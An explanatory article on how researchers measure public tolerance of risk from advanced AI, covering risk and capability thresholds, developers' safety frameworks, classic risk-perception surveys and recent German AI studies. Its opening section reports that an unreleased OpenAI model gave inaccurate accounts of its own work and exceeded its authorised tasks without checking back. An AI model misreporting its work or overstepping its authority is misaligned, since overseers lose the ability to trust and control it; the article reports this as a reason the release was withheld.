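# Asking the Public How Much Risk from Advanced AI Is Acceptable

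## What is being judged, and for which decisions

In surveys of acceptable AI risk, researchers ask ordinary people how dangerous they think advanced AI systems are, what benefits would justify the danger, and how much of it they would tolerate. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which can write software, work through long tasks on a computer and answer questions in most fields. The researchers borrow most of their methods from older studies of nuclear power, medicines and other hazards. They want to learn whether the people who would bear a risk think it is worth taking, which they cannot find out by testing a model. Those people currently have almost no part in deployment decisions, meaning decisions to release, restrict, delay or withhold an AI system. Companies make these decisions, and a case from September 2026 shows roughly how.

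On 28 September OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. But it was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks from end to end without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement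 carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

OpenAI set the standards itself. Rai describes them as the company's own, and none of these reports mentions an outside body that helped set them. OpenAI also made the decision to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out seven weeks later, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts.

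### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The September decision involved two kinds of judgement. *Risk assessment* means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. OpenAI's testers did part of this when they looked for deception and overreach. *Risk acceptance* means judging whether the benefits justify taking an estimated risk. With more testing, OpenAI could have estimated more precisely how often the model oversteps its instructions, but someone would still have had to judge how often was too often.

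People can agree completely on the first judgement and still part ways on the second. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, mention a company whose release of a system raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Read that as one chance in 10,000, and add some invented figures: the weapon would kill 100,000 people, and the same system would speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives. Ana and Ben accept every one of these numbers. Ana multiplies the probability by the harm:

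1/10,000 × 100,000 deaths = 10 expected deaths

Ten is less than 50, so Ana would release the system. Ben thinks no company should run more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000 people, whatever the benefit, because the victims never agreed to the gamble and nobody could undo the harm. The risk from this release is a hundred times his limit. Both positions are coherent, and no experiment on the system would settle the disagreement, because Ana's rule rests on total welfare while Ben's rests partly on consent. Koessler and colleagues observe that a choice between such rules can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely state openly.

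Now suppose two other people share a limit of one in 100,000, but one puts the probability of disaster at one in 10,000 and the other at one in a million. They will also disagree about the release, but better evidence might settle their disagreement. If a survey's only question were "should the company release this system?", each pair would give one yes and one no, and a reader of the results could not tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. This is why survey researchers try to separate *perceived risk*, how risky a person says a thing is, from *acceptable risk*, the level of risk the person says they would tolerate for a stated benefit.

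### Thresholds and preferences

A *risk threshold* turns an acceptance judgement into a rule by setting a limit on estimated risk above which a company may not develop or deploy a system. In the general form given by Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Someone has to choose X and Y, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power chose numbers of this kind long ago.

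AI developers mostly use a *capability threshold* instead, which describes what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is an example. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown software flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-defended real-world systems, with no human involved. It also reaches the level if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. These criteria are demanding, but they don't specify how many attacks would follow a release or how much damage they would do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which itself has to be in units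 of harm and likelihood.

The gap matters in practice because a model can cross a capability threshold and still be released. On 3 September 2026, less than four weeks before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the rating and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber use. Before the launch, OpenAI posted that it would open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and that it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks. Under the company's rules, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, and development must halt until the company has specified safeguards that match the rating. Surveys of the public concern the further judgement of whether the remaining risk is small enough. By late October, Help Net Security reports, a much cheaper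 model at the same level, GPT-6.1 Terra, was open to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, at least according to a Russian-language technology site, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled but think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for companies to depend on. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then work mainly with the capability thresholds. Even so, someone must first decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty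 in all of these. Engineers can inform these choices but have no special authority to make them.

If the public is to have a say, researchers need evidence of what people would accept. An *expressed preference* is one that a person states in answer to a question. A *revealed preference* is one that a researcher infers from what people do or already tolerate. For example, someone who drives to work every day shows roughly how much danger she will accept for the convenience. The popularity of chatbots is only weak evidence that people accept AI risks that fall on others. A user who puts up with wrong answers is accepting a private risk for a private benefit, but cancelling her subscription would not change the chance that a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Before a launch, there is also no behavior to observe. No member of the public could have done anything in September 2026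 that revealed a preference about GPT-6.1 Astra. For decisions of this kind, researchers have to ask people what they would accept, and the evidence will have whatever flaws that method has.

### Who sets the level now

Governments have called for limits on AI risk but largely left companies to set them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". The promise, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, allowed them to define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The European Union's AI Act requires that the remaining risk of systems it classes as high-risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the clause does not say who judges. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks, and provides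 for fines of up to $1 million per violation of those frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after the Seoul summit. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, produced the assessment. It scores each developer on 65 criteria, from 0% for a practice that the framework does not mention to 100% for an exemplary one. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria directly concern acceptable risk, which Stelling and colleagues call "risk tolerance".

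| Developer | Describes in words the most risk it will accept | Attaches a probability to it | Seeks input from the public or regulators on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
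| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

To score high in the last column, a framework needs both a structured process for seeking public input on risk tolerances and conditions under which the developer must take input from regulators. Eleven of the twelve score zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for writing that "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums inform its capability levels, but neither is public consultation. So none of the twelve frameworks describes a procedure for asking people outside the industry how much risk they would accept.

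The middle column is nearly as empty. Several developers describe only the kind of event they want to prevent. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The two companies' figures differ more than tenfold on deaths and more than a hundredfold on money, so they don't share a definition of how large a "catastrophe" is. Neither company says how probable such an event may become before it holds a model back, although a risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability.

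Competitors can influence how much risk a company accepts, even where the public has no say. Stelling and colleagues point to clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let the company judge its safeguards partly by what its rivals do. In the version they scored, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer built dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If several companies reason this way, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise without anyone choosing it.

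The scores call for some caution because they measure what companies have written down. A company may consult people without saying so in its framework, or promise consultation and never hold it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and a 2026 revision of the study still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The overall ranking barely reflects public input, because the study's weights give that criterion less than 1% of the total. The column of zeros is more reliable than the ranking, because a zero means that the scorers found no mention of the practice. Judging that takes much less interpretation than choosing between "partially" and "moderately" addressed.

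Few specialists defend this arrangement as permanent. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds and want a discussion of what society is willing to accept. Touzet and colleagues separate estimating risk from deciding how much to tolerate, and leave that decision to policymakers and democratic deliberation. In one option they sketch, developers would model a system's risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with predetermined societal thresholds before certifying the system for release. They take those thresholds as given. To set a threshold, a regulator could rely on her own judgement, hold a public consultation, wait for a legislature to act, or commission a survey.

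Whether the survey belongs on that list depends on two questions. The first is whether researchers can measure lay risk acceptance, meaning the acceptance of risk by people with no special training, well enough that the result reflects what respondents want and not how the question was worded. The second is whether, if so, the result should count when respondents cannot assess the risk themselves. The example of Ana and Ben suggests a partial answer to the second question, since they were given the probability of an attack and only had to say whether the risk was worth taking. For advanced AI, however, there may be no trustworthy probability to give respondents.

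## Rating scales for risk, benefit and acceptability

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk the public accepts without asking anyone. He assumed that society had reached a nearly optimal balance between the dangers and benefits of its technologies by trial and error. If so, accident records and economic data should show which trade-offs people accept. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) recounts how Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, then estimated the deaths and the dollar benefits per person from activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. Two of his conclusions became well known. The first was that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous. The second was that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000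 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they don't choose, such as food preservatives.

Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The new curves also crossed, so there was no constant thousandfold gap between them. Starr's involuntary curve rested on four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. His other benefit figures were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, but Otway and Cohen show that an equally reasonable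 method gives about $100.

Starr attached caveats, which people who cited him often left out. Better data would not have fixed the approach completely, because accident records show an activity's actual risks, while people decide based on what they believe the risks are, often with poor information. If nobody protested against a high death toll, it may be because nobody knew about it.

### Asking people directly

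In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues studied expressed preferences instead. They asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The respondents were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, and some members' husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the procedure in detail because it reports a 2013 repeat of the study with as few changes as possible.

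Respondents first read that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", but somewhat like voting on laws about nuclear power or highway safety. One group then judged only the risks, considering the chance of dying from each activity, including deaths among workers and bystanders. They ranked the 30 activities by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an activity scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the least risky one. A second group rated only the benefits in the same way, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health.

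Both groups then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", where more safety would not be worth the drawbacks. People who answered "too risky" wrote how many times safer the activity would have to become, and those who answered "could be riskier" wrote how many times riskier it could be.

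These answers become an *adjustment factor*. Suppose one respondent wants driving to be four times safer, another finds the present risk acceptable, and a third would put up with twice the risk. Their factors are 4, 1 and ½. The researchers take the geometric mean, which limits the pull of extreme answers:

∛(4 × 1 × ½) ≈ 1.26

They then divide the average perceived risk by this factor to get the acceptable risk. In the 2013 data, the people who had judged risks gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and an adjustment factor of 7.9:

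50 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 6.3

The table gives this result and six others from Fox-Glassman and Weber. The factors come from the group that judged risks, and some of the divisions are slightly off because of rounding.

| Activity | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Adjustment factor | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
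| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Pesticides | 32 | 31 | 0.7 | 44.5 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

Some of these numbers are hard to take literally. Every respondent had to give the safest activity on the list a 10, so an acceptable risk of 6.3 for motor vehicles means that driving would have to be safer than anything on the list. Skiing has the largest factor in the table, while smoking, which kills far more people, needs no change. A few extreme answers probably explain skiing's factor. Across all activities, two-thirds of the judgements were "acceptable". If that share held for skiing, the remaining third of this 33-person group must have wanted it to be well over a thousand times safer on average. The group that had judged benefits gave motor vehicles a factor of 4.7 in an identical task, which raises their acceptable risk from 6.3 to 10.5.

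In the original study, respondents judged half of the risks too high, 40% acceptable and 10% lower than necessary. They saw the dangerous activities as neither especially useful nor especially useless. But once the researchers had adjusted the risks to acceptable levels, risk correlated with benefit, at 0.42 among people who had judged risks first and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits first, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This fits Starr's general idea that people tolerate more danger in return for more benefit. The relation is weak, though, because even at the higher figure benefit accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

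The relation did not replicate. Among Fox-Glassman and Weber's 75 respondents, recruited through an online labour market, the same correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. The 2013 rankings of activities by perceived risk and by benefit were close to those from 1978, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.91. The 2013 respondents also agreed with one another less about the adjustment factors than about either risks or benefits. The result that failed to replicate was therefore the one about acceptable risk, which a regulator setting a threshold would most want to know. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that many of these activities really had become safer by 2013, and that League members may have had stricter standards. Both samples are also small, so the replication doesn't show that the original relation was a fluke, only that it shouldn't be treated as established.

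### From nine qualities to two factors

Starr thought voluntariness was the main reason people accept some risks and reject others. Fischhoff and his colleagues suspected that other qualities mattered too, so they had respondents rate each activity on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far people can control it through skill, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how often a mishap is fatal.

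Many of these ratings are correlated. Activities rated as voluntary, for example, also tend to be rated as controllable and familiar. *Factor analysis* uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with fewer combined ones. The researchers first average the respondents' ratings, which gives each of the 30 activities nine numbers, and calculate how strongly each scale correlates with every other across the activities. They then find the weighted combination of scales that captures the most variation, followed by a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. These combinations are the factors, and a scale's *loading* is its correlation with a factor.

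In the 2013 data, two factors captured 84% of the variation. The first loaded most on ratings of risks as unknown to the people exposed (0.98), new (0.88), unknown to science (0.85) and delayed (0.83). The second loaded most on dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and the potential to kill many people at once (0.85). Researchers call the first *unknown risk* and the second *dread risk*. The two factors were less distinct in 1978, when dread and the potential to kill many people at once loaded about equally on both, and later studies settled the labels.

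Nuclear power shows how much these qualities can matter. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein report that it scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but respondents found them more familiar and less dreadful. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes per year, but the lay ratings did so only moderately. Lay people's errors in estimating deaths explain only part of this gap. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by the same three researchers, reports that lay people asked to estimate yearly deaths give figures somewhat like the technical ones. Their ratings of "risk" differ from their own estimates of deaths because they also consider factors such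 as catastrophic potential and threats to future generations.

Experts and lay people were partly answering different questions, so not every gap between their ratings should be read as public ignorance. They probably also disagreed about facts. Almost 40% of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, whereas an official American study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

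The factors also help predict how people will react to an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine accidents that each killed one or two people, and to rate how far each would serve as a warning of worse to come. A combination of the dread and unknown factors correlated at 0.92 with these ratings. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody immediately, yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people took it as evidence that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. On this view, the number of deaths does not reliably predict how much an accident will matter to the public.

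### What the averages hide

All of these correlations compare activities, using each activity's average rating across people. Averaging makes the results more stable because careless answers tend to cancel out, but real disagreements cancel out too. If half of a sample rates nuclear power 7 for dread and the other half rates it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it 4.

Averaging can even hide a relationship between risk and benefit that exists in each person's ratings. Suppose Clara thinks more dangerous technologies are more useful. She gives bicycles 20 points for risk and 20 for benefit, and nuclear power 80 for both. David thinks more dangerous technologies are less useful. He gives bicycles 20 for risk and 80 for benefit, and nuclear power 80 for risk and 20 for benefit. On average, bicycles score 20 for risk and nuclear power 80, but both score 50 for benefit. A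 researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that risk and benefit are unrelated, although they are perfectly correlated in each person's ratings, positively for Clara and negatively for David.

Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 analysis in which Tiemann and Tiemann found that some respondents saw trade-offs, as Clara does, while others were polarised, like David. A mixture of the two groups could have produced the 1978 finding that perceived risk and benefit were only weakly related. The 1978 study could not have detected the mixture, because one group of people judged risks and another judged benefits.

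Slovic and colleagues used data from 95 lay respondents to test how much their own results depended on averaging. Across the 30 activities, average dread correlated at 0.68 with average perceived risk. When they instead compared different people's ratings of the same activity, the correlation averaged only 0.19. For the severity of a mishap, the figure fell from 0.71 to 0.26. So dread predicts which activities a group will call risky much better than it predicts which people in the group will call a given activity risky. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because individual answers are noisier than averages and because dread cannot explain disagreement about bicycles if hardly anyone dreads bicycles. Still, a regulator has to decide about one technology at a time, and for that decision the disagreement between people is what matters. People who thought an activity riskier also tended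 to want its risk reduced more, and this relation weakened less than the others, with an average correlation of 0.43.

### Germans rate 71 statements about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the rating method to AI. They recruited 1,100 people in Germany from an online pool of survey participants and describe the sample as representative of the population in age, gender, education, employment and region. The 71 statements described tasks AI might do in the next ten years, such as making medical diagnoses, and outcomes it might lead to, such as criminals misusing it. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random, so each statement received about 230 ratings.

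Respondents rated every statement on several six-point scales between opposites: will not happen or will happen, low risk or high risk, useless or useful, and negative or positive. The last scale measured overall value, and the risk scale measured risk to the respondent personally. The researchers dropped another scale, on harm to society, because its results tracked personal risk so closely (a correlation of 0.93). Respondents seem either to have seen no difference between the two or not to have tried to distinguish them.

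The researchers report the averages as percentages, with 0 as neutral. Across all statements, perceived risk averaged +35%, benefit −5% and overall value −20%. Respondents gave the highest risk scores to AI that criminals misuse (+68%), AI that supervises people's private lives (+67%) and AI that determines warfare (+66%). They rated medical diagnosis the most useful (+32%) and AI that improves health the highest in overall value (+24%). Their ratings of a development's likelihood had no significant relation to their ratings of its value.

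Brauner and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much risk and benefit each contribute to overall value:

value ≈ 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk

A statement that scores 10 points higher on risk tends to score 5 points lower on value, and about 7 extra points of benefit would offset this. Benefit counts for somewhat more than risk, and together they account for 96% of the variation in value between statements. The researchers also fitted a model with an interaction between risk and benefit, which gave similar weights (0.67 for benefit and −0.49 for risk). The interaction was not significant, so they found no sign that benefits count for less when the risk is high.

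There are several reasons not to treat this as an exchange rate between risk and benefit. The 96% describes 71 averages, and individual ratings were much more scattered. Those for risk had a standard deviation of 56 percentage points around their mean of 35. "Useful" and "positive" are also close in meaning, so the 0.90 correlation between the two scales isn't surprising. And a straight line fitted to averages could hide limits that individuals hold. Ben would refuse any release above a fixed level of risk, whatever its benefits, so his value ratings would drop sharply at that level. If the sample were full of people like Ben, each with a different limit, averaging their ratings would turn those drops into a smooth slope, and everyone would appear to reason like Ana.

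In the German survey, unlike in 1978, higher risk ratings went with lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of −0.52 across statements and −0.64 across people. AI may really be less useful where it is riskier. But the same person rated both the risk and the benefit of each statement, and someone who dislikes the idea of AI in warfare may rate it as dangerous, useless and negative all at once. Their risk rating would then already include a judgment about whether AI in warfare is worth having, which would blur the distinction between perceived and acceptable risk.

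*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that nearly all survey research on AI attitudes studies variables and their relations across the whole sample, so it cannot find groups of people who combine their concerns in different ways. Age and gender are unlikely to reveal these groups, since they explained only about 4% of the variation between people in perceived risk in the German data. The German study of legal AI, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), adds that general ratings do not show what people base them on.

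Researchers have also put the same questions to experts. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares academic AI experts with the public on the same 71 scenarios and finds both shared and divergent views. In 2024, the Pew Research Center made a larger comparison in the United States, surveying more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that the experts in the Pew survey were significantly more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. Neither comparison can establish who is right. The experts may have better information, they may care more about the benefits because they work on the technology, or, like the experts of 1979, they may use words such as "risk" more narrowly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, which also compares the public with people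 who work on AI, separates concerns that evidence can settle, such as AI's effect on employment, from more subjective questions on which people are less likely to change their minds. Risk acceptance is mostly a subjective question.

### From a score to a limit

In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff explains why so many people want a defined level of acceptable risk. It would give designers a clear target and let regulators settle the questions of value once, when they write the standard. Ratings do not supply such a level. The score of +66% for AI that determines warfare, for example, is not a probability. On a five-point scale, one person may give AI a 4 because she expects a disaster within ten years, and another because even a one-in-a-million chance of mass death alarms him. Neither has said what probability they would tolerate, and their scores do not imply that a 3 would be acceptable.

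The 1978 adjustment factor comes closer, because "eight times safer" sets a limit relative to the present, which a regulator who knows the current death toll can convert into a number. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, a factor of 7.9 would imply a limit of about 5,000, provided that respondents had roughly the right toll in mind. A regulator can't make this conversion for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because there is no yearly death toll to divide.

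## Asking people to explain their trade-offs

Someone who rates AI in the courts as risky may be worried about wrong verdicts, which better software might prevent, or about a judge without empathy, which better software would not fix. Kimon Kieslich, Sophie Morosoli, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked for reasons as well as ratings in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*. They surveyed 488 members of an online panel in Germany from 10 to 24 June 2025, using quotas to match the sample to the public on age, gender and education.

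Their method was *scenario-based elicitation*, in which people read a short story about a technology in use and then react to it. The story gives people with no technical background something concrete to judge, but it also makes some risks and benefits much easier to see than others.

In this story, brown water comes out of Julia's pipes and her landlord, Alex, doesn't reply. Julia describes the problem to a generative AI tool, which drafts a legal complaint, attaches her photos and emails, and points her to a small claims court. Filing costs her €50, far less than a lawyer would. Alex also consults an AI tool, which encourages him to make the repairs. At the court, both use another AI tool on tablets. Alex learns from it that he may owe extra damages, and Julia reads that a settlement could help her because her lease has two years left. They agree on one month's free rent, and the tool drafts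 the agreement.

The story covers two uses of AI. *Legal consultation* means asking an AI tool about one's rights or having it draft documents, and *legal mediation* means having it propose a settlement. The EU's AI Act treats mediation as high-risk but not consultation, according to Kieslich and colleagues. For each use, respondents described in their own words the risks and benefits for individuals, organisations, social groups or society. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that its benefits outweigh its risks, and explained their rating.

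### Turning free text into counts

To count the risks and benefits, two of the researchers each read 100 random answers to every question and wrote a *codebook*, a list of categories with rules for when each applies. They merged their codebooks and recorded up to three risks or benefits per answer. Some categories are hard to tell apart. For example, the worry that users will type in one-sided information and the worry that the AI doesn't know the law belong in different categories, but "It's only as good as its data" could go in either.

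The researchers checked their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.63 for consultation risks, 0.72 for consultation benefits, 0.73 for mediation risks and 0.82 for mediation benefits. If each answer gets one code and coders would agree on 10% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.63 means they agreed on about 67% of answers, and 0.82 means about 84%. Kappa was lowest for consultation risks, which had the longest list, with 20 options. The broad pattern of common and rare concerns is probably reliable, but small differences between categories are not.

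For legal consultation, the researchers found 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit. Respondents most often mentioned the risk that the AI makes mistakes, followed by gaps in its data or legal knowledge, then the lack of a human element. Fewer than 5% of answers mentioned risks such as a rise in lawsuits once complaints become easy to draft. Respondents mostly hoped for help with procedure and savings in time and money. For mediation, mistakes were again the most common concern, but the lack of a human element came second.

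Kieslich and colleagues accept that the count of 17 risks against 8 benefits doesn't show whether people find a use acceptable. Someone who lists three small risks and one large benefit may still think the benefit outweighs the risks. The 17 risks also come from 488 people combined, and a group that large can produce a long list even if each person thinks of only one or two. That is a good reason to ask many people when looking for overlooked risks, but the length of the list doesn't show that a typical respondent has considered most of the risks on it.

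### Reasons that conflict

The researchers had planned to count the explanations of the ratings too. After reading 100 answers to each question, they decided that the reasons varied too widely for a workable codebook. Instead, they used *thematic analysis*, picking out passages, grouping them into themes, and rereading the answers to revise the groups. This keeps detail that counting would lose, but it doesn't measure how many people gave each reason. The researchers admit that another team might have found different themes, and there is no kappa to test this.

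The largest theme in the responses is the role of people. One respondent wrote that human communication "will always beat AI", while others wanted a person to check the output. Another would let AI help with an out-of-court settlement but thought a judge must decide in court. A single rating can't express that last view, because the respondent accepts one use of AI and rejects another.

Respondents also disagreed about neutrality. Some expected an incorruptible adviser, while others had noticed that a chatbot often changes its answer when a user says it is wrong. On access to justice, one person welcomed help for people who can't afford a lawyer, while another feared that people less used to technology would lose out to those who know how to use it. Some thought AI could relieve overloaded courts, but others replied that legal cases are too individual for a system that learns from patterns.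 Answers about how far to trust the output ranged from never relying on it in a dispute to using it to catch overlooked points.

Evidence could settle only some of these disagreements. Researchers could use a thousand tenancy disputes to test whether a chatbot gives in to pressure, but no test would show whether a person has a right to a human judge.

### What the rating measures

Kieslich and colleagues measure "risk acceptance" with a five-point item on whether a risk is worth taking. Like a score for perceived risk, the answer doesn't show what level of risk a person would tolerate. Suppose Eva thinks the AI gives seriously wrong advice in 1 of every 100 cases, and Felix thinks it does so in 20. Both may answer 4. If a test then showed 10 serious errors per 100 cases, Eva might withdraw her support and Felix might become more enthusiastic.

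The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, with standard deviations of 1.13 and 1.15. If the panel were like a random sample, the margin of error would be about 0.1, so the lean towards benefits is small but probably not due to chance in who answered. These averages don't show that most people feel lukewarm. The table shows two invented samples of 100 people, each with almost the same average and spread as the real answers on consultation.

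| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (do not agree) | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 37 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 34 | 51 |
| 5 (fully agree) | 13 | 9 |
| Average | 3.29 | 3.28 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 1.11 |

Sample A has a large undecided middle and no majority in favour, while Sample B is split into two camps, with 60% in favour. A regulator might try to inform the public in the first case and negotiate a compromise in the second. The conflicting reasons suggest that the real sample included both firm opponents and firm supporters, but we can't tell how many of each without the full distribution.

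The researchers also tested which characteristics go with higher ratings. Only the belief that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased was significant for both uses. A respondent who scored 4 on that belief instead of 2 tended to rate the balance of benefits and risks 0.54 points higher for consultation and 0.63 points higher for mediation. Age, political position and education were significant for one use or the other. How much people said they knew about AI, how often they used it, and whether they thought the German legal system was fair had no significant effect on either rating.

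Together, the nine characteristics account for about 11% of the variation in ratings (adjusted R²). Using the average to guess everyone's consultation rating gives a typical error of 1.13 points, and knowing all nine characteristics only reduces it to about 1.07. The link with perceived fairness is also hard to interpret, because someone who calls AI trustworthy has already said something close to "its benefits outweigh its risks", and a general liking for AI could produce both answers. The study doesn't show that making a legal tool fairer, or persuading people that it is fair, would raise acceptance.

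### One small dispute

All these results are limited to one story, a dispute over some plumbing and a month's rent, and respondents rated the severity of its risks at 3.02 out of 5. Several said their acceptance depended on the kind of case. One saw advantages "in simple cases, such as this rental dispute", and another thought the AI would miss personal factors that matter most in criminal law. The same people might have answered very differently about a child custody case.

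Nothing goes seriously wrong in the story, either. Both parties choose to use the AI and agree to the settlement, and they could still have gone to trial. But the researchers define mediation more broadly, as an AI tool taking the place of a human judge, with results that may or may not be binding. Some respondents may have rated the voluntary talks in the story, while others rated an AI that issues rulings. This could help explain why two uses that the law treats so differently got nearly the same average rating. Respondents may also see the two uses as equally acceptable, or they may have carried their first rating over to the second, and we can't distinguish these explanations from one story.

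Wording and context probably matter a lot. When Brauner and colleagues asked Germans about AI "deciding on legal cases", without a story, people saw high risk and little benefit. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but people given only that phrase may well think of a criminal trial rather than the broken shower that the story brings to mind.

### Ten uses and a condition for changing one's mind

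*Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) covered more uses in less depth. About half of its 197 online participants judged AI in five jobs, including lawyer and primary school teacher, and the rest judged five health uses, such as medical advice and meal planning. For each use, people read a short description and said whether anyone should develop such a technology. Those in favour then completed a sentence saying it should be developed "because..." and another saying it should not be developed "if...". Opponents completed sentences saying it should not be developed "because..." and should be developed "if...".

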